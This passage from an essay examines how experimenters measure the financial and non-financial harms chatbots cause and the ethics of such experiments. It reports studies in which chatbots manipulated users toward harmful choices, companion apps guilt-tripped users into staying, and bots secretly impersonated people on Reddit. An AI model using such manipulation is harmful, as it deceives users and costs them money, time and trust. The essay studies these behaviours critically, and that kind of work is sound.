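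Suppose Dana would pay at most 1 euro extra for a shirt in heavier cotton after reading a plain list, and at most 3 euros extra after talking to the chatbot. She paid 2 euros extra, so she is somewhere between 1 euro worse off and 1 euro better off. If the chatbot falsely told her that the cheaper shirt shrinks, the experimenter can discard the 3-euro figure and conclude that she lost 1 euro. If it told her only true things about durability, the experimenter doesn't have that reason to discard the 3-euro figure, and may even have grounds to discard the 1-euro figure, because it was based on less information.

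Sugden objects to looking for a correct preference behind inconsistent choices. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), he, Infante and Lecouteux argue that behavioural economists often treat a person as a perfect reasoner trapped inside an error-prone mind, without showing that any such reasoner exists. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes judging markets by the opportunities they give people to get what they want and are willing to pay for, even if their wants change from day to day.

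On this view, the 38 percent who contradicted themselves on the plain screen may not have made a mistake. Perhaps they had no settled price for their data, and the figure they gave in the survey is no better a measure of its value to them than the choice they made a few minutes later. This is a strong objection to using earlier valuations of things people have never had to price. It applies less to Bogliacino and colleagues' second experiment, where participants knew what each feature was worth because the researchers had told them and paid them accordingly.

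The disagreement also matters less when a company hides or misstates the terms. A shopper who doesn't know that a package sells her data has little opportunity to refuse, whether or not her preferences are consistent. Farronato and colleagues' correction is similarly modest, because it changes what a user believes the X does and leaves her preferences about tracking alone. The dispute is hardest to settle when a chatbot says nothing false and the customer ends up wanting something she didn't want before. If Dana would have refused the 14-euro shirt at noon and is glad to have it at one o'clock, Bernheim and Rangel's method gives a range that includes both a loss and a gain, and Sugden would not ask which of her two preferences was right.

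## Whether experimenters may make participants lose money

To test whether a chatbot costs people money, experimenters have to let participants make choices that can leave them with less money. But research ethics requires experimenters to avoid harming participants, so setting up a loss becomes harder to justify as the evidence that someone lost money gets stronger.

### What the rules forbid

*Read the Belmont Report*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, reproduces the principles that a national commission laid down in 1979 for research on human beings. Under the principle of respect for persons, people should take part voluntarily and with adequate information. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research, and the commission warned against choosing people because they are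 easy to manipulate. It named economic harm as one of the risks researchers have to consider.

Akbulut and colleagues cite the Belmont Report for their view that inducing real harm in an experiment is not defensible, but the report is less strict. It accepts that researchers may have to expose people to some risk to learn what is harmful, and tells them to weigh that risk against the benefits to participants and society, with special weight on the effects on participants. By that standard, a possible loss of 50 pence is easy to defend in a study that might protect millions of customers, as long as participants know they could lose it. It would be very hard to defend costing a poor participant a week's rent, however useful the result.

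Whether a participant has lost money depends on what her final payment is compared with. If she receives 10 pounds and leaves with 6, she is 4 pounds worse off than if she had kept everything, but 6 pounds better off than if she had stayed at home. The experimenter can report a loss of 4 pounds while telling the ethics committee that nobody will leave with less money than she brought. This defence is weaker if the experimenter advertised the 10 pounds as pay for an hour's work, because the participant has then lost part of her wages.

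### Choices with nothing at stake

The safest design uses hypothetical choices. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed imaginary problems with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half got financial problems: choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The rest got emotional ones, such as a conflict with a close friend.

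For each problem, participants read a request from an imaginary user and rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. One option suited the user best. In the financial problems, the other three were a product that showed signs of being a scam, one that cost more than the user's budget, and one with a low starting price but a subscription that would exceed the budget over time. In the emotional problems, the harmful options were avoiding the issue, venting and self-blame.

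A neutral chatbot had instructions to help the user. A manipulative one had the hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and a second manipulative one had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt and false urgency.

| Share of cases | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
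| Financial: ended up favouring the best option | 48% | 15% | 16% |
| Emotional: shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: ended up favouring the best option | 66% | 37% | 40% |

Each participant contributed three cases. The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8 percent for the neutral chatbot and 62.3 percent for the manipulative one. Shifts to a harmful option include moves from one harmful option to another, which may have left the imaginary user no worse off. The rows on the best option, which combine two of the paper's categories, avoid this problem and show a drop of about 33 points in the financial problems.

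Sabour and colleagues treated each person's three answers as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results. But even if everyone had answered the same way all three times, the difference in harmful financial shifts would still be too large to attribute to chance.

No participant could lose money. Everyone received 80 yuan (about 8 pounds) for roughly an hour, and the bonuses rewarded good conversations and prompt completion rather than good choices. This let the researchers test a likely scam and a doubtful medicine, which they could hardly have sold to people for real. They also excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness, which protected people the study might have distressed but may have removed some of those a chatbot could manipulate most easily.

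The drawback of this safety is that no participant bought anything. Sabour and colleagues counted the option a participant rated highest as their choice, but someone can rate a dubious fitness tracker 8 out of 10 without buying it.

Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, combined 28 studies comparing the values people state hypothetically with those they state when real money is at stake. The median ratio of hypothetical to real values was 1.35, with some ratios far higher. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, found that people choosing between safer and riskier lotteries became more cautious when the real prizes were raised twentyfold or more. Raising hypothetical prizes by the same factor made little difference. So a participant who would risk an imaginary 1,000 pounds on a chatbot's advice might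 well refuse to risk real money.

The use of imaginary choices casts more doubt on the 61 percent figure than on the gap between the chatbots, because the neutral group's choices were imaginary too. The gap could still shrink if people with money at stake checked the manipulative chatbot's claims more carefully. An experimenter could test this by giving everyone the same chatbot and randomly assigning real or hypothetical stakes, with any real losses kept small enough to be acceptable.

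### Pretending that the money is real

Pretended stakes give participants a reason to take care without putting their money at risk, but the experimenter has to lie to them. The Belmont commission did not discuss outright lies in detail. It allowed researchers to withhold information if the study truly needed this, if any undisclosed risks were no more than minimal, and if they had an adequate plan for debriefing. It also told them to distinguish disclosure that would ruin a study from disclosure that would only be inconvenient.

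Akbulut and colleagues have a good case for hiding the chatbot's goal, since participants who knew it was promoting the riskier fund would have reacted differently. Their case for pretending about the money is weaker. The market replay they described to participants never ran, but they could have run it on old prices and paid people accordingly. A British participant could then have lost at most 50 pence of an extra pound, and would have known the risk beforehand. The invented non-profits are easier to defend, because real ones have reputations that could sway participants, and the researchers might not have wanted to fund political campaigns. But Hackenburg and colleagues raised money for real organisations in their petition experiments. Offering participants a real risk of losing 50 pence would arguably have shown them more respect than deceiving them about the replay.

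The pretence may also affect the result. Outside the laboratory, a suspicious donor can search for a charity's name before giving. The researchers kept participants in the browser window, which protected the pretence but removed one of the main defences against a fraudulent appeal.

### Small losses from the experimenter's money

If participants can lose only money the experimenter gave them, he can let the loss stand without lying. Zac and Gal's 15-euro clothing budget worked this way. But people may be less careful with money they have just received. Thaler and Johnson's *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990) found that people who had just won money were more willing to gamble, and called this the house-money effect.

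This probably inflates the share of people who stake a bonus, in both the chatbot and control conditions. Suppose 60 percent of chatbot users and 50 percent of the control group stake money the experimenter gave them. With their own money, the figures might be 12 and 10 percent. The chatbot would still raise the share by a fifth, but it would add 2 people per hundred instead of 10. Thaler and Johnson studied gambles, so their result applies less directly to donations or shopping.

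An experimenter could weaken the effect by having participants earn the money in a dull task first, or by paying it a week early so that they come to think of it as theirs. The result would then be better evidence about ordinary spending, but taking the money would be harder to justify for the same reason.

A cap on losses protects participants further, and most real-stakes experiments have a low one. In the fund experiment, choosing the worse fund cost investors a few pence. The experimenter learns how many people make a mistake at that cost, but can't scale the loss up, because fewer people may make the mistake when more money is at stake. If 40 in 100 people follow bad advice that costs them 10 pence, the average loss is 4 pence. Scaling that up to a stake of 100 pounds gives an average loss of 40 pounds, but if only 10 in 100 follow the advice at that stake, the average loss is 10 pounds.

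Raising the cap creates another ethical problem. If a participant is to risk losing 500 pounds but not leave poorer than she came, the experimenter has to give her 500 pounds first. The Belmont commission warned that an excessive reward can be an undue influence, because it may lead people to agree to something they would otherwise refuse. Someone short of money might sign up for a distressing study hoping to keep the 500 pounds.

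### Giving the money back

Repaying participants afterwards lets the experimenter record a real decision and then restore what they lost, but only if they don't expect the repayment. If the experimenter announces it beforehand, their choices no longer affect their payment, and the stakes are hypothetical again. If the experimenter keeps it secret, participants have to believe they are losing money that the experimenter always intended to return, which for them is almost the same as pretended stakes.

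The experimenter also has to decide whom to repay. Suppose 100 participants each have 10 pounds, and a chatbot persuades 30 of them to waste 4 pounds each. Repaying those 30 costs 120 pounds and leaves everyone with 10 pounds, and nobody is poorer for more than an hour. With purchases or donations, however, the experimenter first has to judge who lost. Refunding every donor would mean deciding that none of them wanted to give, and asking them would raise the same difficulties as offering a second choice after a debriefing.

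If an experimenter refunds participants' losses without telling them beforehand, publishing the study reveals the refund. People who take part in the experimenter's next study may then expect their money back and choose more carelessly.

### Who is lying when a chatbot lies

Experimental economists worry about deception because they use money to motivate participants, and this works only if participants believe what they read about their payment. Someone who learns that a charity in one study was invented may not believe in a real one in the next. Online participants often take part in many studies, so much of the harm from one team's deception falls on other researchers. The journal *Experimental Economics* does not publish studies that deceive participants.

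Psychologists often study behaviour that would change if participants knew the study's purpose, and they are more willing to allow deception. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception if the study's value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can, and they may not deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

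Many economists distinguish between saying something false and leaving something out. On that view, Akbulut and colleagues clearly broke the economists' rule against deception when they told participants about a replay and non-profits that did not exist. Luguri and Strahilevitz also broke it with the fake subscription charges in their dark-pattern experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues only omitted whether their fundraisers were people or machines, and Save the Children was a real recipient.

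Chatbots make the rule harder to apply. When one participant lies to another in Gneezy's deception game, the experimenter isn't considered to have lied, because the game allows lying. A chatbot, however, follows the experimenter's instructions. Greubel and colleagues paid investors as promised, but told their chatbots to answer that listing all the possible payouts was impossible. An investor who asked got a false answer that came, in effect, from the researchers. The German economists' association gave the study ethics approval, so its reviewers evidently did not consider this disqualifying. The Belmont commission might have objected, because it wanted researchers to always answer direct questions about the research truthfully.

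Liu and colleagues handled this better by warning quiz takers that their partner might not help them. After that warning, a false argument is part of a game participants have agreed to play. The warning probably makes them more suspicious than ordinary customers, so the experiment may understate how many people a chatbot could mislead.

### The Reddit experiment

The participants in these studies at least knew that they were in one. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment without users' knowledge on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers' AI bots posted 1,783 comments over four months, according to The Decoder. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a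 Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The forum's moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* quotes the researchers' instructions to the model, in which they claimed that users had given informed consent, so the model need not worry about ethics. The article also reports their defence that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

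A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025) that the ethics committee had reviewed the project in 2024 as one of four studies on reducing political polarisation. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports another spokesperson as saying that the committee had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were "not legally binding". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval. The committee gave the project's leader a formal warning but judged the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

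Nobody lost money, and the committee may have been right that the risks were small. But low risk does not replace consent, because people can object to being used in an experiment even if it does them no harm. If the bots had persuaded users to buy something, the lack of consent would also have made the loss harder to put right. The researchers had no list of the people who read the comments without replying, so they could not have repaid or debriefed them.

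The secrecy had a scientific advantage, because people who don't know they are in a study can't adjust their behaviour to suit it. The researchers could have kept much of that advantage by asking members to join a study lasting several months and telling them that some replies would come from AI, but not which ones. The Belmont commission accepted this kind of consent, in which people know they are taking part but learn some of the details only at the end.

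### What a debriefing can repair

A debriefing easily corrects a false belief about money. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz, so participants could not skip the news that the replay was invented. Sabour and colleagues told participants which option had been best in each problem and why the others could do harm. This mattered because most participants who had used a manipulative chatbot called it helpful.

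Changed opinions may be harder to restore. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, gave people false feedback on how well they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones. Even after learning that the feedback was false, people still tended to judge their ability by it. The effect largely disappeared when the debriefing also explained how such impressions can persist. In the policy studies, Akbulut and colleagues measured participants' views before the debriefing, so their results don't show whether people who had come to support facial recognition, perhaps out of fear, changed their minds again afterward.

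People who leave early may never see the debriefing. Some of those who quit at Luguri and Strahilevitz's aggressive screens may have gone on believing that a company had signed them up for a paid plan, unless the researchers contacted them later. An experimenter who pretends to charge people should have a way to reach everyone who starts the experiment.

### If only companies run the experiments

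A common argument for allowing riskier studies is that companies will run them anyway. A shop can test two sales chatbots on its customers without asking an ethics committee, and it can keep the results to itself. Companies can also put much more of people's money at stake than a laboratory could. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, some readers paid for months of a newspaper they had meant to cancel. A laboratory could hardly make volunteers do that, but for the publisher it was an ordinary offer. If universities refuse to study real losses, regulators may learn about them only when a company's internal documents come out in a lawsuit.

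This is a good argument for independent research, but it doesn't show that the research has to be secret or costly to participants. The Zurich researchers also appealed to the public's need to know, and then withheld their results. *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* quotes a statement that the researchers also failed the wider research community, because their experiment undermined "public trust in science". Economists make a similar complaint about lying to participants.

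Researchers can also measure real losses by removing an existing influence. Suppose a shop's chatbot already steers customers towards expensive shirts. A researcher could randomly give half the customers an honest chatbot instead. If customers with the honest chatbot spend 10 euros on average, while the others spend 11 on shirts they value no more, the usual chatbot costs each customer an average of 1 euro. The study did not cause that loss, and it spared half the customers from it. The researcher would still be watching the other half lose money, so he should end the study as soon as the evidence is clear.

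The shop has to agree to such a test, and it has little reason to do so if it expects an embarrassing result. A regulator could make the test a condition of a settlement.

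## Harms that a count of money does not show

An experimenter who records only payments won't know that a participant lost an hour of her time. He also can't refund that hour, whereas he can cap or refund a loss of money.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner, and some users say goodbye to them before leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how the chatbots reply. They tested six popular apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o and the companion exchanged four pairs of messages, and then the researchers sent a goodbye picked at random from a prepared list.

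Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The average is 37.4 percent without Flourish and 31.2 percent with it. The paper's abstract gives 43 percent, which matches neither figure, and describes the farewells as "real", although the researchers sent them from their list.

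The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 Americans chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Participants then had to say goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of the replies, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

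| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Curiosity: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
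| Guilt: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

The paper's headline claim that manipulative replies increased engagement up to 14 times refers to the number of messages. Time in the chat rose about sixfold at most, by 82 seconds.

Nobody in the chat experiment paid anything. The researchers gave participants a bonus of 17 cents for each extra minute, but did not announce it beforehand so that nobody would stay for the money. People who got the curiosity reply stayed longer and therefore earned about 23 cents more on average than the control group. An experimenter who counted only money would conclude that the manipulation had benefited them.

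Enjoyment and guilt did not explain why people stayed. Curiosity partly explained the extra time after the curiosity reply. Anger was linked to more messages but not to more time, which suggests that angry participants sent short retorts. These explanations are less certain than the effects themselves, because the researchers randomised the replies but not the feelings, which they asked about only after the chat. They also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, including one who offered to come back after eight in the evening.

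Participants said goodbye because the session required it, so some may not have minded staying. Even so, the last column shows a problem with relying on complaints or cancellations to detect harm. The curiosity reply kept people longest, and they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it gave them no more reason to quit. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, which announces a talk by De Freitas, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people who perceive a manipulative intent.

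### Minutes, secrets and beliefs

Eighty-two seconds is a trivial loss for one person. But Chai and Replika have millions of active users, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), and a million such farewells would take up about 23,000 hours. Whether those hours are a loss depends on what users would otherwise have done. Someone who puts off sleep loses more than someone who would have opened another app.

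Users also give companions personal information. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. ("Steering" in the title refers to a technique for adjusting the model, not to steering people towards an option.) The researchers created five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences. Each participant was randomly assigned to one version and to discussing either personal and emotional topics or British politics.

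Participants' comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 on a 100-point scale and was 2.5 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. People who discussed emotional topics were 4 points more comfortable than the others in the first week and 9 points more in the fourth. The scale doesn't measure what they revealed, and revealing something to a chatbot may never do harm. Suppose Dana tells a companion about a gambling debt, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a leak will cost her $5,000. Her expected loss is $5, but an experiment that tracked her money for a month would almost certainly record no loss.

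A false belief can also cost nothing for years. If a chatbot convinces Dana at 40 that her pension will keep pace with inflation when it won't, she may save too little and not discover the mistake until she is 70. Claude misled people in Liu and colleagues' quiz, but the debriefing corrected their false beliefs within the hour.

Kirk and colleagues found a change in belief with no immediate financial cost. After a month, participants who had used a warm version of the chatbot agreed more that AI systems are really conscious, by about 5 points out of 100, though most still didn't believe it. A single conversation had no detectable effect. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious, but a friendly manner is poor evidence either way, and the researchers varied only the chatbot's manner. The belief could matter later, for instance by making someone reluctant to cancel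 a paid AI companion.

### Attachment that brings no benefit

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of emotional dependence, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

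Fang and colleagues also report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. This does not show that the chatbot harmed them, because lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial compared only different ways of using a chatbot, so it can't show whether participants would have been better off without one.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. In a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The sample was small enough to miss modest effects, but the comparison is a useful check on the idea that wanting to return to a companion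 shows addiction.

Kirk and colleagues' larger trial gives more reason for concern. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Meanwhile, they became sadder about ending their conversations, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. They were about 6 points sadder with the warm versions. Yet a month with a warm version had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with a month with a cold one.

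The researchers estimate that 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They regard this as an early sign of dependence, and it appeared in about one more person in every 23 with the warm versions. But many people can feel a little sadder about losing something without depending on it. The researchers also think that displacement of better activities describes their results better than severe addiction does.

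Their data suggest one such displacement. People who discussed emotional topics every day ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with 1,506 others who had talked to the chatbot only once, the politics group had better emotional health and the emotional group had about the same. The researchers did not randomise this second comparison, but if it is sound, the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that participants could have spent on something better.

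The trial also included a costly choice that did not involve money. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent of the month-long users did. Kirk and colleagues say they were twice as likely to do so as people who had a single conversation, but the figure is an odds ratio of 2.02. That implies about 28 percent said goodbye after one conversation, so the month-long users were about 1.6 times as likely to do so. Giving up time is more convincing evidence of attachment than a rating, though some people may just have been polite.

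### Losses that take months to appear

Four weeks may be too short for some harms to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. The researchers could not assign people to a year of companionship, so something else might explain the link. For example, someone whose friends had moved away might have both used the app more and felt worse. Only 439 of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey answered the second. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but the correction relies on assumptions about why they left.

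Emotional dependence can also become a financial loss later. Suppose Dana uses an AI companion for free for six months and becomes attached to it. The company then charges 15 dollars a month, and she pays for two years although she no longer enjoys the conversations. She has spent 360 dollars, but an experiment that ended in the fifth month would have recorded no financial loss. The harm would also be hard to trace to the conversations that made her attached.

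In longer studies, more people drop out, and the control group may start using a similar chatbot, which would make the difference between the groups smaller even if the harm were large. An experimenter could instead limit the trial to a month and ask participants for permission to check on them a year later. That would detect lasting effects of a month's use, but not the effects of using the chatbot all year.

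### The same loss for different people

Suppose a chatbot persuades two customers to spend 30 dollars each on something useless. One has 2,000 dollars in his account. The other has 20, so her bank charges her a 35-dollar overdraft fee and she buys less food that week. An experimenter who records only the purchases will count two equal losses. If he also checks their bank accounts, he will find that she lost 65 dollars, but that figure still leaves out the food she went without.

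A researcher could adjust losses for wealth, as Wu and colleagues did when they divided the price of a flight by the traveller's wealth. A loss of 30 dollars by someone with 2,000 dollars would then count the same as a loss of 30 cents by someone with 20 dollars. It is plausible that a dollar lost by the poorer person should count more, but no experiment can show whether it should count a hundred times as much, because that depends on how much priority the poor should have.

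Non-financial harms are also unevenly distributed. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed over 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. The average harm across all users could therefore be close to zero even if a few people were seriously harmed. After the goodbye experiment, one participant wrote on Reddit that the chatbot's reply reminded him of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left. Others found the same reply merely irritating.

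Even a large trial will usually miss rare harms. If a chatbot caused a mental health crisis in one user in 10,000, there would be about an 80% chance that none of the 2,028 participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial would have one. Trials that exclude vulnerable people, as Sabour and colleagues' did, are even less likely to find such harms. Reports from users and doctors may be the only practical way to learn of them, although they rarely prove the cause.

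### People outside the conversation

Manipulation may harm someone other than the participant. If a shop's chatbot falsely tells Dana that a rival's lamp overheats, and she therefore buys the shop's equally good lamp at the same price, she is no worse off, but the rival has lost a sale. To record this harm, the experimenter would have to count honest sellers' sales as well as participants' money.

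Damage to trust is harder to see, because it can make the measured losses fall. Suppose following an honest shopping chatbot saves a customer 5 dollars, following a dishonest one costs her 3, and she can't tell them apart. If half of all chatbots are dishonest, following their advice gains her 1 dollar on average, so she listens. If 70 percent are dishonest, following it loses her 60 cents on average, so she stops. An experimenter who then tests a dishonest chatbot on customers like her will measure no loss, even though they have given up the 5 dollars that each honest chatbot could have saved them.

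Dvorak and colleagues' games suggest that damaged trust is a realistic concern, since people trusted ChatGPT less when they knew it was making the decisions. An experiment could test for this damage by exposing one group to a dishonest adviser and then giving everyone an honest one. If the exposed group ignored good advice more often, its lost earnings would measure part of the damage.

### Asking what people would pay

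One way to include these harms is to estimate their value in money. The experimenter could ask users how much they would pay for a companion that lets them leave without pressure, or calculate the value of their lost time. Putting different harms in the same unit makes it possible to compare them with the benefits. This approach also allows for differences between users, since some people hate a clingy chatbot and others hardly notice.

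The figures depend heavily on the method used to obtain them. Eighty-two seconds are worth 23 cents at the 17 cents a minute that De Freitas and colleagues paid, but 96 cents at the 42 dollars an hour that Farronato and colleagues used. Users are also likely to overstate what they would pay for a better companion, because of hypothetical bias.

A greater difficulty is that people can only pay to avoid a harm they recognise. The curiosity reply did not increase users' wish to quit, so they might offer nothing to avoid it. A user who becomes dependent on an AI companion may also pay more to keep it, and an experimenter who treats payment as a measure of value will record a larger benefit. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, using a warm version of the AI for a month increased people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points, with no detectable improvement in their health.

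How much someone would pay to avoid a harm also depends on how much money she has. If two users find guilt messages equally upsetting, the one with 20 dollars left this month might pay 50 cents to stop them, and the one with 2,000 dollars might pay 10 dollars. Adding up these amounts would make the richer user's distress count 20 times as much.

The experimenter could instead ask how much the company would have to pay each user to accept the messages. The poorer user's budget would no longer limit her answer, though she might still settle for less because she needs the money. People usually demand more to accept a harm than they would pay to avoid it, so the choice of question can change the result considerably. Asking what users would pay also implies that the company may pressure them unless they pay it to stop, whereas asking what they would accept implies that they are already entitled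 to leave in peace. The latter seems the better starting point for a person who has just said goodbye.

### Why money is still worth counting

The case for counting money is strong despite all this. Dollar losses can be compared across experiments, whereas a rating often has no clear meaning outside its own study. In De Freitas and colleagues' last experiment, people who read the neutral reply "Okay. That's all for now" rated the company's legal liability at 58 out of 100 but the case for suing it at only 17. The guilt message raised these ratings to 76 and 31, so the differences are informative, but nobody could read the 58 as an amount of harm.

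A financial loss is also hard to fake. A participant can claim to be upset without losing anything, perhaps because she has guessed what the researchers hope to find, but giving up a real dollar makes her poorer. Financial loss is also close to the kind of harm courts can remedy, since a judge can order a company to repay a subscription fee. Where the law allows compensation for distress, the judge has to choose an amount, and nobody can return the time a user spent with a chatbot she had stopped enjoying.

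If regulators counted only money, companies would have a reason to take people's time and personal data instead. Experimenters can reduce this risk by also recording other measures and reporting each one separately, so that a small gain on one does not hide a serious loss on another.

Regret is the simplest measure to add. A week later, the experimenter can ask participants in both the treatment and control groups whether they wish they had chosen differently. This would catch purchases that seemed good only while the chatbot was praising them, and perhaps time that people wish they had spent differently. It would miss most false beliefs, because people who still believe what the chatbot told them would see no reason for regret.

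Later behaviour can reveal harms that participants don't notice or don't like to admit. An experimenter could record whether participants return to the app, how late at night they use it, and whether they follow honest advice afterwards. The experimenter would still need some idea of what is good for them, since returning every day could be a sign of dependence or of a useful product.

Wellbeing scales would detect loneliness, anxiety and a gradual loss of contact with friends, but they suit studies of repeated use better than studies of a five-minute conversation about a lamp. The effects are also likely to be small. An experimenter who compared only final scores would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues needed fewer because they adjusted for how each person had felt at the start.

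Finally, he can record which tactics the chatbot used. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, reviewed hundreds of existing lists of dark patterns and compiled a list of 37 that could occur in chatbots (CDT, 2026). Checking transcripts against such a list would catch process harm even when the participant resisted and lost nothing. This check would be less useful for a chatbot whose users become attached to its ordinary manner. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked with a version only somewhat warmer than the typical model released in 2025.
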